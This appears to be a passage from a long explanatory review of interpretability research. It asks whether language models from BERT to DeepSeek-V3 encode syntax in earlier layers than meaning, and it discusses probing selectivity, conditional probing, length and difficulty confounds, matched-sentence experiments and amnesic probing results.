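Tenney and colleagues had their probe learn one set of layer weights for all sentences, which hides any differences between sentences. Niu and colleagues built a probe called GridLoc that can weight the layers differently for each sentence. At every layer, GridLoc learns how much weight to give each word and combines the word vectors into one. It then learns how much weight to give each layer's combined vector and predicts the label from the result. They applied GridLoc to the ten tests from Jawahar and colleagues, using the 12-layer BERT. They trained it from 20 random seeds, which set the probe's starting values, and recorded 30 rounds of training for each, giving 600 results per test.

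The correlation with the pipeline was 0.503 with the surface tests included and 0.134 without them. This agrees with the reanalysis of the older data and is based on far more runs, but it uses the same ten tests and the same disputed labels.

The layer with the most weight also varied from sentence to sentence. For six of the ten tests, its standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) was more than one layer. On the test for swapped neighbouring words, the standard deviation was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another, and only the first seed produced a cluster of sentences at layer 12. Since most of the syntactic and semantic peaks in the older data lie between layers 6 and 9, a single run can easily put two tests in the wrong order. Some later work guards against this. For example, *Derivational Probing* (2025), which still uses the expected layer to study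 syntax in BERT, averages over five seeds and reports the variation.

GridLoc's weights for words were much steadier. The probe usually relied on the same words at every layer: the verb or its ending to determine the tense, and the conjunction between clauses to detect whether they had been swapped. The exception was the test for the depth of the syntax tree, where the probe favoured different words at different layers. Prepositions got the most weight at layer 3.19 on average, and nouns at layer 7.33. Niu and colleagues see this as evidence against the pipeline, because one kind of information, word class, is useful at layers far apart. But this doesn't establish that BERT recognises prepositions before nouns. The weights show which words help a probe estimate the depth of a tree, and prepositions may help for reasons that have little to do with when BERT identifies them.

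### What does a probe's accuracy measure?

All of these analyses assume that a probe's success reveals something about the model, but a probe is trained on thousands of labeled words and might learn much of the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the list of 45 word classes, so that *doctor* might always count as a preposition. Knowing grammar doesn't help with these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on real word classes minus its accuracy on the random tags.

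Hewitt and Liang tested the two layers of ELMo with a linear probe, which predicts labels from weighted sums of the numbers in a vector, and with a stronger probe that has a hidden layer of its own:

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real word classes | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Stronger | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
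| Stronger | 2 | 97.0% | 88.2% | 8.8 |

The stronger probe learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its high accuracy on word classes shows little about ELMo. The slightly higher scores at layer 1 may come from the probes recognising words and recalling their usual class, although several studies had taken these scores as evidence that the lower layer represents word class better. Layer 1 is closer to the original word vectors, and both probes memorised more easily from it. The linear probe reached 96.3% even on an untrained network running on ELMo's word vectors.

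Selectivity is a useful warning, but it doesn't cleanly subtract the probe's contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags drops sharply when the probed model has random weights, so that accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that memorising is part of knowing a language, and they see no reason to prefer probes that are bad at it.

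Their main argument is more radical. They define what a vector R reveals about a label T as the mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal probe that has seen the vector. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence S and nothing else, so they cannot contain more information about the label than the sentence does. Two different sentences will also practically never produce the same vectors, so in principle one could work back from the vectors to the sentence. Nothing is lost either, and I(T; R) = I(T; S).

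Under this definition of "information", the pipeline disappears. At layer 0, the vector for one word contains no context, but attention can bring in the whole sentence at layer 1. An ideal probe could then extract both the grammar and the meaning from that vector, and higher layers would add no information. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend using the strongest probe available, since a weaker one underestimates the information.

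They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, in eleven languages. BERT's vectors yielded more information about word class in only five of them. BERT did better on dependency labels in every language, but by 12% at most. In Basque, BERT seemed to reveal less about word class than fastText, which the theory rules out. The researchers attribute this result to too little training data for the probes. They concede that BERT may make grammatical information easier to extract, and call for a rigorous measure of how easy it is to extract.

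### Information that a probe can use

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply with a comparison to encryption. An encrypted document and its plain text contain the same information about the document's topic, but only the plain text is of any use to a reader without the key. The layers of a model could do something similar to decryption. To measure this, the researchers choose a family V of probes, such as all linear ones, and count only the information that those probes can use. If f(R) is the probability that a probe f gives to the correct label Y after seeing the vector R, then the remaining uncertainty is

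H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log f(R) that any probe in V can achieve,

and the usable information is H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R), where H_V(Y) is the uncertainty without the vector. Unlike mutual information, this can increase from one layer to the next.

This makes it meaningful again to ask where grammar becomes readable, but the answer holds only for a particular family of probes. Stronger probes narrow the accuracy gap between layers. In Hewitt and Liang's ELMo experiments, layer 1 beat layer 2 on word class by 0.6 percentage points with the linear probe and by 0.3 with the stronger one. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on, the gap fell from 5.2 points to 3.0. The order did not reverse in either case, so the read-out order survives a moderate change of probe, even though an ideal probe would find no order.

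Tenney and colleagues' warning that a model may not use what a probe finds has since gained support. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) examined 32 models and found that the syntactic features they could extract with probes did not predict how well the models performed on tests of grammar. Such criticism seems to have led researchers to run fewer probing studies on two-directional models. In their review, Graichen and colleagues counted 27 in 2022 and 11 in 2023, after an influential critique by Yonatan Belinkov.

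Hewitt and colleagues also used their definition to separate what a layer has worked out from what the word alone would reveal. Suppose a vector records only the unusual word classes, such as *run* as a noun. It would score badly, because most words are in their usual class, yet it contains just the information that requires context. In conditional probing, the probe therefore receives the original word vector B alongside the vector h(ℓ) from the layer under study. The result is

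score(B and h(ℓ)) − score(B alone),

so a layer loses nothing by having forgotten what B already provides.

They applied this to RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with 12 layers. The ordinary method shows information about word class declining in the later layers. The conditional method shows that only the part already in the word vectors fades, while the part that depends on context lasts much deeper into the network. The differences between layers also shrank for dependency labels, but the pattern across layers stayed the same for entities and sentiment (whether a sentence is positive or negative).

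So part of the apparent decline of syntax in the upper layers was a loss of information about word identity. This weakens the view that a network finishes with grammar and then moves on to meaning. Grammar may still become readable first, since information can appear in early layers and remain in later ones.

### Distance between the words

Peters and colleagues suggested in 2018 that tasks appear in order of how far apart the relevant words are. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) tested this in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, using seven of the eight tasks from Tenney and colleagues and leaving out parts of speech. They defined the context length of an example as the distance between the first and last words that the label concerns. For an entity, this is the length of the name, and for a dependency, it is the span from one linked item to the other.

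They confirmed the original measurements on the 12-layer BERT and disputed only the interpretation. When they included longer examples, the expected layer rose for dependencies, semantic roles, coreference and relations. Within every range of lengths, dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities, but dependencies of length 9 or more had a higher expected layer than entities of length 3 to 5. Looking only at the averages would therefore have ranked the two tasks in the opposite order from the one that holds at every length.

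Slobodkin and colleagues could obtain 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by changing the mixture of lengths for each task, including one in which semantic roles and relations come before entities. But seven tasks have 5,040 possible rankings, so some pairs must keep their order whatever the lengths. Many of the 196 also require mixtures that no ordinary text would contain. In a more realistic comparison, the researchers gave two tasks at a time the same distribution of lengths. The gap between one pair became more than 50 times larger, a change of 1.24 layers, while the gap between another shrank by 86%, or 0.73 layers.

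Distance therefore explains only part of the order, because tasks still differ when their lengths match. Controlling for length can also support the pipeline. At equal lengths, dependency parsing comes before entity recognition, as in the abstract of the BERT paper. But when the lengths differ, one can't read the order of two tasks directly from their expected layers.

Some tasks about meaning involve very little distance and can come early. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) identified the neurons, the single numbers within a layer's vectors, that were most useful for each task. For example, the neurons for semantic tagging, which labels the meaning of individual words, were mostly in the lower and middle layers. Those for chunking, which divides a sentence into short phrases, were mostly in the middle and higher layers. The study also found that BERT's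 most useful neurons were spread over all its layers.

### Difficulty and the number of labels

Difficulty is hard to separate from meaning because semantic tasks tend to be harder. Among the eight BERT tasks, Niu and colleagues found a strong correlation between difficulty and scatter (0.879 in absolute value), so either could produce a late average.

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, made a cleaner comparison by varying difficulty within syntax. They trained a probe to predict word classes, then tested it separately on words used in their most frequent class and words used in a less frequent one. Both groups shared the same probe and set of labels, but only the second really needs context. In another pair of tasks, the probe had to find a word's parent, which is the word it depends on, or its grandparent, which is the word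 the parent depends on. They used seven 12-layer BERT models, each for a different language, and averaged over ten random seeds.

| Average over seven models | Layer with the best accuracy | Layer with the largest gain | Share of all gains made at layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual word class | 3.6 | 2.1 | 24% |
| Unusual word class | 6.1 | 1.3 | 35% |
| Parent | 6.1 | 2.1 | 20% |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 | 16% |

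In all seven models, accuracy on unusual word classes peaked at a later layer than accuracy on usual ones, by 2.5 layers on average. The syntactic tests of Jawahar and colleagues peak at layer 7.3 on average and their semantic tests at layer 8.6. A difference in difficulty within one syntactic task can therefore shift a peak by more than the 1.3 layers between the syntactic and semantic tests. This doesn't prove that difficulty produced the order in BERT, but a later peak isn't evidence of semantic processing unless the tests are matched for difficulty.

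The number of labels in each task is a less plausible explanation for the ordering. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, probed Dutch text with 16 labels for word class, 34 for dependencies, 5 for entities and 2 for coreference. They found roughly the same order of tasks as in English, with word class first and dependencies and coreference last. If probes needed more layers to tell more labels apart, coreference should have come first.

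Hewitt and colleagues provide a more direct check, since they probed ELMo with both a coarse set of 17 word classes and a finer set made for English. With either set, the ordinary method found that the lower layer added 0.20 bits of usable information to the word vectors and the upper layer added 0.16. So far the number of labels explains little, though word class is an easy task and a finer division might matter more for semantic roles.

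None of these experiments compares a syntactic task with a semantic one while keeping difficulty, distance and labels the same. That comparison would be the fairest test of the pipeline, but it may be hard to construct, because a question about meaning that is as easy and local as one about word class might be answerable from the word alone.

### Peak or first appearance?

In a real pipeline, the tagger is at the point where the program adds the tags, however long later stages keep them. Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that researchers should locate information in a model in the same way, by where it first appears and not by where it is easiest to read. They adapted conditional probing to compare each layer with the one directly below:

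gain(ℓ) = accuracy(h(ℓ) and h(ℓ−1)) − accuracy(h(ℓ−1)).

For word classes, the order is reversed, as the last two columns of the table above show. Accuracy on unusual classes makes its largest gain at an earlier layer than accuracy on usual ones, and more of its total gain comes at layer 1. This is probably because the word alone is a good guide to a usual class, so the probe starts with high accuracy and has little to gain. For an unusual class, the word alone is misleading, so the first bit of context helps a lot, and small improvements then continue up to a later peak.

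The expected order still holds for parents and grandparents, but more weakly. The layer with the largest gain is about the same for both, but the first three layers contribute 67% of the gains for parents and 61% for grandparents. The large early gains for grandparents also suggest that the probe may be using fairly shallow clues. Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge that the measure could count the same information as a gain more than once if it became more and less readable from layer to layer, since information can bypass a layer through the residual stream.

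Results also differed across the seven models. Accuracy on unusual word classes peaked at layer 4 in the Finnish model and layer 11 in the German one. When the researchers compared how much the first one, two or three layers contributed, no comparison gave the same result in all seven models. The models differ in training data as well as language, so the cause is unclear. Still, an order found in one BERT model may not hold in another with the same design.

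### One task, many layers

The Dutch results are more favourable to the pipeline. De Vries and colleagues found a similar order of tasks in BERTje, a BERT model for Dutch, and in multilingual BERT. The layer weights for word class and dependencies were also much the same for encyclopedia articles and news, which suggests the choice of text had little influence. But the weights always peaked earlier in multilingual BERT than in BERTje.

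They then examined word class, using a separate probe for each of the 13 sets of vectors in each model, including layer 0. All 26 probes classified the same 85% of the test words correctly, so any difference between layers comes from the remaining 1,720. Among these, accuracy on closed classes, which rarely gain new words, rose over about the first six layers and then levelled off. The probes could recognise nouns in early layers, while their accuracy on verbs kept improving for longer. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers.

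Some words changed label more than once. The probes for BERTje correctly labelled *Duitstalig* ("German-speaking") as an adjective in the first layers, then as a proper noun at layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and finally as an adjective again. De Vries and colleagues find this mistake reasonable, since the word's meaning is somewhat like a name's. They suggest that meaning matters more than word class for the model's final predictions, which would explain why some classes become harder to tell apart in the upper layers. This partly supports the pipeline, because meaning seems to displace grammar there, but it happens with adjectives and adverbs and hardly at all with the closed classes. They advise people who use BERT's vectors to combine several layers instead of picking the one with the best overall score.

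## Do newer and larger models show the same order?

Most of the experiments on layer order used BERT, whose larger version has 336 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model from December 2024, has 671 billion, about 2,000 times as many, and processes text from left to right. Santiago Acevedo, Alessandro Laio and Marco Baroni examined it in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*. They see their results as partly confirming the pipeline, because meaning becomes prominent later than syntax but doesn't replace it.

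### Matched sentences in DeepSeek-V3

Acevedo and colleagues compared pairs of sentences that share either their syntax or their meaning. They used other language models to write 2,098 sentences in 96 patterns, each a sequence of word classes. For example, *The weary traveler stopped at an inn* has the same pattern as its "syntax twin", *A clever fox hid behind a bush*. They also paired sentences with paraphrases that had a different structure, such as *The rules must be followed with care* for *We must carefully observe the rules*.

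A model has a separate vector for each token, so the researchers represented a whole sentence by either joining the vectors of its last few tokens end to end, which preserves their order, or averaging them, which discards it. They used the last six tokens to study syntax and the last three to study meaning.

Their measure of similarity never compares a sentence directly with its twin. It takes the original sentence that is closest to the one about the traveler, finds that sentence's twin, and asks how close this twin is to the one about the fox. The closest twin has rank 1, the next closest rank 2, and so on. If r₁ is the average rank over all sentences, r₂ is the average when one starts from the twins instead, and N is the number of sentences, then

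similarity = 1 − (r₁ + r₂) / N.

The similarity would be 0 if the two sets had nothing in common, since both average ranks would be about N/2, and almost 1 if close neighbours in one set were always close neighbours in the other. With 2,000 sentences, a similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an average rank of 300, so even with a high score, many close neighbours in one set may not be close in the other.

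For syntax twins, similarity stayed above 0.7 at every layer when the researchers joined the vectors, and above 0.4 when they averaged them. For paraphrases, similarity was low in the early layers, high in the middle ones, and dropped clearly only at the last layer. Averaging raised the scores for paraphrases, which makes sense because paraphrases express the same meaning in a different word order.

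DeepSeek-V3's later layers keep the syntactic information and add meaning to it, as the residual stream allows. If they replaced syntax with meaning, the similarity between twins should have fallen as the similarity between paraphrases rose. But the balance between syntax and meaning does shift. The researchers calculated how much of each sentence's vector lies in the direction typical of its syntax and how much in the direction typical of its meaning. The syntactic share was larger in the early layers and the semantic share in the central ones.

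The high similarity between twins in the early layers is weaker evidence of syntactic processing than it seems. Twins share few words, but by design they have the same word classes in the same order, and most word classes can already be read from the vectors at layer 0. Joining the vectors in order therefore tends to line up nouns with nouns and prepositions with prepositions, even before the model has computed how the words fit together. Paraphrases lack this advantage because they differ in both wording and structure.

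Repeating the tests on two smaller models, Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b, gave very similar results for syntax. In Gemma, however, the similarity between paraphrases peaked much earlier and then fell to its lowest point in the network, which didn't happen in the other two models. So even among recent left-to-right models, meaning doesn't have a fixed position.

### Taking syntax or meaning out of a vector

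Acevedo and colleagues then tested whether they could remove syntax without affecting meaning, and the reverse. To represent a syntactic pattern, they averaged the vectors of sentences that share it. These sentences mean different things, so their meanings should largely cancel out in the average, which is called the *syntactic centroid*. To represent the meaning of a sentence, they averaged the vectors of its translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. This average is the *semantic centroid*.

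To remove the syntax from a sentence's vector X, they subtracted the part of X that lies in the direction of the syntactic centroid S:

X′ = X − (X·S / |S|²) × S.

Here X·S is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |S| is the length of S. If X is (3, 4) and S is (2, 0), then X·S is 6 and |S|² is 4, so we subtract 6/4 = 1.5 times S from X. This leaves (0, 4), so it removes only the part of X in the direction of S. Subtracting S itself can make two sentences look alike if they have almost nothing in that direction, because it gives them a shared part.

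Removing the semantic centroid affected the similarity between syntax twins about as little as removing the centroid of an unrelated sentence. Removing the syntactic centroid lowered the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the central layers, though less than removing the semantic centroid did. The researchers suggest this asymmetry arises because syntax includes information that matters for meaning, such as a noun's position relative to the verb. They also say the asymmetry fits the view of syntax as an autonomous module.

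But a second test gave a different result. The researchers trained a linear probe to identify a sentence's pattern, and separately checked whether the sentence's own paraphrase was among the three paraphrases closest to it. The table gives the success rates at the best layer of each model:

| Removed | Test | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2-7b | Gemma3-12b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pattern | 85% | 82% | 86% |
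| Nothing | Paraphrase | 85% | 91% | 55% |
| Meaning | Pattern | 85% | 82% | 86% |
| Meaning | Paraphrase | 66% | 66% | 42% |
| Syntax | Pattern | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Syntax | Paraphrase | 90% | 92% | 64% |

Removing syntax made the pattern almost impossible to identify, but it made paraphrases easier to find in all three models. These were single runs, so the one-point gain in Qwen means little, but the nine-point gain in Gemma is harder to dismiss. A simple explanation is that a paraphrase has a different structure from the original, so removing structural information makes the two look more alike.

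The first measure of similarity may have fallen because it partly reflects syntax. It measures whether sentences that are close together have paraphrases that are close together, and syntax can raise this score without adding any meaning. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to change the structure of each sentence, for example from active to passive. If sentences with the same structure often received the same change, both the originals and their paraphrases would group by structure. Removing the syntax from the originals would then break up this match and lower the score, even if no meaning was lost. This explanation would account for both results, but the experiments don't test it.

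In either case, the asymmetry can't show whether DeepSeek-V3 needs syntax to work out meaning. The researchers altered vectors they had already taken from the model and didn't run the rest of the model on the altered versions. If an early layer had used a sentence's syntax to compute its meaning, the result could still be in a later layer's vector after the researchers removed the syntax from that vector.

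The sentences were also simple. All were statements of six to ten words without proper nouns, so they could contain few of the long-distance links that BERT handles in higher layers. In addition, a sequence of word classes does not fully determine a sentence's structure. The researchers point out that *I ate the mango with a spoon* has the same sequence as *I liked the twist in the plot*, although *with a spoon* describes the eating and *in the plot* describes the twist. They checked examples of every pattern and found that each pattern nearly always had a single structure. The patterns are therefore reasonable labels for structures, but the experiment never required the model to tell apart two structures with the same word classes.

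### Both in the middle

In DeepSeek-V3, meaning appears most clearly in the central layers, where most researchers have also found syntax. Graichen and colleagues collected 56 probing studies that report which layers make syntactic information easiest to recover, and these were most often the middle layers. The studies usually describe syntax as stronger there but still present in other layers. They also differ in which layers they call "middle" and which "upper". Graichen and colleagues conclude that the layers transform information gradually and with much overlap, rather than in separate modules.

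Acevedo and colleagues connect their result to a "high-dimensional abstraction phase", which Emily Cheng and others, including Laio and Baroni, described in 2025. This is a group of central layers in which the vectors vary in more independent ways than they do in earlier or later layers. The idea is that the model forms a description of the text there that is less tied to the particular words, before the last layers predict the next word. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that the central layers mainly process meaning, because sentences with the same meaning become most similar there, even across languages. But their test may miss syntactic work in the same layers, because similarity between twins is high from the start and has little room to rise when the model processes syntax.

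*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied 25 models, from BERT to Qwen2.5-7B, in six languages. An earlier version, *Echoes of BERT* (2025), reported that the pipeline persists in modern models. The published paper is narrower and compares a word's identity with its inflection. In *walked*, for example, the identity is *walk* and the inflection is the past tense. Linear probes could recover inflection throughout the network, while word identity was prominent in early layers and became harder to recover in deeper ones.

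This agrees with the persistence of syntax in DeepSeek-V3, and with the finding by Hewitt and colleagues that the apparent decline of word class in RoBERTa was a loss of information about the words themselves. It doesn't show that grammar comes before meaning, because neither word identity nor inflection is the meaning of a sentence. The early peak for word identity even reverses the usual account in one respect, since the information that fades with depth is closer to vocabulary than to grammar.

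Li and Subramani also found that some models compress their middle layers, so that a few directions account for most of the variation between vectors. This can be consistent with the high-dimensional phase, because a few directions may contain the largest differences while smaller differences remain in many others. Probes still recovered inflection accurately from the compressed layers, but steering (adding a vector to the model's internal vectors to change a feature such as tense) worked less well there.

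Some knowledge of language is hard to classify as either syntax or meaning. An argument-structure construction, for example, is a sentence pattern with a meaning of its own. The pattern of *She baked him a cake* suggests a transfer, even though *bake* doesn't. Liu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, reports that information about such constructions emerges in BERT's early layers, separates most clearly in the middle layers and remains in the later ones. These constructions have no obvious place in a pipeline that finishes processing a sentence's form before starting on its meaning.

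### Small phrases before whole clauses

An order can also exist within syntax. In *Derivational Probing*, Taiga Someya and colleagues (2025) asked whether BERT processes small phrases before connecting them to the main verb. In *The concert caused a major stir*, the small phrases are *the concert* and *a major stir*, and the larger structure links *caused* to *concert* and *stir*.

They used a structural probe, a method that John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019. It doesn't assign labels to words. It learns a matrix B that transforms the vectors so that the distance between two words,

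d(i, j) = |B × h(i) − B × h(j)|,

is close to the number of links between them in the sentence's dependency tree. *The* and *caused* should be two apart, because the path runs through *concert*. The researchers then recover a tree by connecting all the words with the shortest possible total distance, and count how many links are correct.

Someya and colleagues applied this probe to 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia and calculated an expected layer for each part of the structure. In both sizes of BERT and for all four sentence types they tested, the links to the main verb had a higher expected layer than the links inside phrases. They call this a bottom-up derivation because the smaller parts come first.

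The distance between linked words could explain some of this result. In *The concert caused a major stir*, linked words are on average 1.3 words apart within phrases and 2 words apart when one of them is the verb. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, measured the effect of distance separately for 42 types of grammatical link. They trained structural probes on five models, including BERT, GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. In all five, the probes' accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. In BERT, probes recovered long links better from deeper layers, so an order from short to long links would look much like an order from phrase to clause.

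Factors other than distance also affected accuracy. The probes did well on the link between a passive verb and its auxiliary, as in *was thanked*, and badly on links between clauses, such as the one between *burned* and *forgot* in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Vigneaux and colleagues fitted a regression to predict accuracy on each type of link from the average distance, the spread of distances and the diversity of possible heads (the head is the word on which the other depends). Together the three explained 74% of the variation between types of link, and accuracy was lower for those whose heads had less similar meanings.

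This last effect makes it harder to separate syntax cleanly from meaning. If a model represented "object of a verb" as a purely abstract relation, similarity between verbs shouldn't affect the probe's results. Part of the effect may come from the probe itself, because it uses a single matrix for every verb. Vigneaux and colleagues trained only one probe at each point in the network, and they say nobody has yet shown that the models use the structure these probes recover.

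BERT's order from phrases to clauses also didn't carry over to GPT-2. In an appendix, Someya and colleagues report that small phrases and links to the verb had nearly the same expected layer in two sizes of GPT-2. Both models processed the same sentences, with the same distances between linked words, so distance alone can't explain the order in BERT. Reading direction may matter. GPT-2's vector for *the* can't reflect the later word *concert*, so the link between them has to be recoverable from the vector for *concert*. Links inside English phrases often run from an earlier word to a later head, so a left-to-right model might lose the advantage that BERT has with them. Someya and colleagues warn that their method can't track how GPT-2 builds a structure word by word.

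Someya and colleagues also asked whether the timing matters for performance. They tested BERT on sentences like *The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes*, where it should prefer *avoid* to *avoids*. The larger structure tended to appear too early when the smaller BERT got the verb wrong, and too late when the larger BERT did. They infer that there is a best range of layers for connecting the subject to the verb, but the evidence is weak because the two models made only 16 and 17 errors in 1,000 examples and showed opposite patterns. In both errors the paper illustrates, the noun between the subject and verb was also plural (*The senators behind the architects avoid*), so even a model that had picked the wrong noun should have chosen the right verb.

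### From single words to analogies

Meaning is also spread across a range of layers. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed ten models for 58 properties of words, most of them based on people's ratings or performance in word tasks. Five of the models, including BERT, process text in both directions, and the other five, which have up to 32 billion parameters, process it from left to right. Properties of usage, such as a word's frequency, were easiest to recover in earlier layers, while properties such as concreteness and pleasantness were easiest to recover in later ones.

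This order was broadly similar across the models. The correlation between any two models' rankings of the properties was above 0.30, and for some pairs within each of the two groups it exceeded 0.70. Frequency is not a syntactic property, so this is another case where the order runs from simple to complex information without a step from grammar to meaning.

The exact depths depended heavily on how each word's vector was obtained. The three methods were giving the model the word by itself, putting it in a fixed question about its meaning, and averaging its vectors over 50 natural sentences. Isolated words produced later peaks and larger differences between layers. With words in context, the profiles were flatter, and large parts of the network reached 80% to 90% of the best score. A study that used only isolated words could therefore conclude that meaning is found mainly in late layers, even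 though sentences would have shown it in almost all of them. The last layer was never the best one for any of the properties.

Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, looked at more complex kinds of meaning in two Llama models from Meta. The smaller one has three billion parameters and 28 layers. Bogdan gave it short texts such as "An apple" and trained classifiers to predict features such as whether the object was edible. These single-object features were clearest in layers 2 to 7. Relations between two objects, such as a church and an organ, were clearest in layers 8 to 12, and analogies in layers 10 to 15. To recognise a valid analogy, the classifier had to distinguish *Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken* from a version with the egg and the chicken reversed.

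In this model, the meaning of a single object is clearest in the first quarter of the network. This is compatible with the low similarity between paraphrases in the early layers of DeepSeek-V3, because recognising an apple takes less processing than recognising that two differently built sentences mean the same thing. It doesn't fit the idea that early layers handle syntax and later ones handle meaning. Bogdan didn't test syntax, so the experiment can't show whether syntax or meaning comes first.

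The depth also depended on which word's vectors Bogdan read. When about 100 words of filler followed the text and the classifier used the last word of the filler, the same information appeared in deeper layers. Filler before the text made almost no difference. A left-to-right model has to carry information about the apple forward to a later word, which seems to put it in deeper layers there, even though it is no more abstract.

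The results were less orderly in the larger model, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. Relations and analogies were clearest around layers 12 to 16, then became less clear, and returned around layers 25 to 33. Bogdan suggests that large models may move up and down in abstraction or have several hierarchies side by side. The two peaks were more obvious in what the layers add to the residual stream than in the stream itself, so the layers in between may have been adding something else while the earlier information remained available. The difference may also come from training rather than size, because the larger model had been trained further to follow instructions and Bogdan compared it with a version of the smaller model that had not.

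### What models learn first

The order is clearer during training than across layers. Acevedo and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on Pythia-6.9b, a model whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. They measured how much of a sentence vector's squared length lies in the direction of its syntactic centroid and how much lies in the direction of its semantic centroid. The syntactic share reached up to about half very early in training. The semantic share built up more slowly, in the central layers.

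Li and Subramani similarly found that inflection settled into a stable form early in training while the representation of word identity continued to change. It makes sense for word classes and endings to come first, because learning that a noun or an adjective probably follows *the* can improve a model's predictions even when it has learned little else.

But the comparison in Pythia may exaggerate how late in training the model learns meaning. The semantic centroids come from translations into six languages that Pythia's developers didn't intend to train it on. The researchers suspect that it learned them from text included in its training data by accident. In that case, the semantic share can grow only once the model knows some Arabic or Turkish and represents it much as it does English. The model could have understood the English sentences well before then. A test with English paraphrases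 at each stage of training would avoid this problem.

The syntactic share had just risen sharply after 512 of the 143,000 training steps, but it was distributed over the layers differently than at the end of training. The model learned about word classes early and then kept changing which layers represent them.

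## Do models need syntax in order to compute meaning?

Only an intervention can show whether a model uses grammar to work out what a sentence means, just as it took an intervention to tell apart the two toy networks that sorted sums of digits into odd and even. Researchers have to change the model's representation of the grammar during a forward pass, run the remaining layers on the changed vectors, and see whether its representation of the meaning changes too. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* reports an asymmetry between removing syntax and removing meaning, but that result did not come from such a test.

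### A two-way test

The ideal test needs sentences whose meaning one can't guess from the words alone. In *Maria was thanked by her doctor*, Maria is the subject but the doctor does the thanking, although a patient thanking her doctor would be more plausible. One would remove from an early layer the information about which noun is the subject, then ask the model who thanked whom. In a second run, one would remove from an early layer the information about who thanked whom, then check whether a probe at a later layer can still identify the subject.

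Damage of any kind can make a model worse at both tasks, so each removal needs a control that disrupts the vectors just as much without aiming at syntax or meaning. If M is accuracy on the test of meaning and S is accuracy on the test of syntax, then

D(syntax → meaning) = M(random removal) − M(syntax removed),

D(meaning → syntax) = S(random removal) − S(meaning removed).

Suppose a model identifies the thanker in 90% of sentences when intact, 85% after a random removal and 60% after the removal of syntax. The dependence of meaning on syntax is then 25 points, because 5 of the 30 lost points come from general disruption. In a syntax-first model, this dependence should be large and the dependence of syntax on meaning should be near zero. If both are large, that would suggest that syntax and meaning each help to compute the other. If both are near zero, that would suggest that the model computes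 them separately, as in the first toy network, provided that the removals worked.

That condition is hard to meet. The residual stream still contains the words, so later layers may rebuild the syntax that researchers removed. Information about grammatical subjects also overlaps with information about who acts, so removing one may remove the other. Matching the controls for size is also difficult. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) takes the sensible approach of switching off, at each layer, a set of features that may signal a grammatical violation and, in a separate run, an equally large random set. It also requires the first removal to affect ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones. Nobody seems to have run the full two-way test on a language model, but several studies have run parts of it.

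### Removing syntax from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information about a grammatical property from BERT's vectors and measured how well the model could still predict words. They trained a linear probe to predict the property, then subtracted the part of each vector that lay in the directions the probe used. A new probe could usually still detect the property from other directions, so they repeated the process until a probe did hardly better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. They also gave the correct labels back to the altered model and retrained its final step, to see whether this restored its ability to predict words.

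The intact 12-layer BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. Removing information about 12 word classes reduced this to 62%, compared with 90% for the random control, and restoring the information raised it to 97%. Removing information about where phrases start and end did not reduce accuracy, although probes could predict these labels with over 80% accuracy. So BERT's final step uses word class, but it doesn't use everything that a probe can find.

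The result for dependencies is much less clear. Accuracy fell to 7%, but it also fell to 12% when the researchers removed random directions instead. The method had removed 738 directions from vectors of only 768 numbers, and restoring the labels brought accuracy back only to 74%. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and compared the original method with more precise ones. One of these, mean projection, removes 41 directions, one for each dependency label. Each direction is the difference between the average vector for words with that label and the average for all other words.

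| Property removed | Original method | Its random control | Mean projection | Its random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 9% | 5% | 79% | 94% |
| 45 word classes | 15% | 5% | 65% | 94% |
| 12 word classes | 73% | 90% | 87% | 94% |

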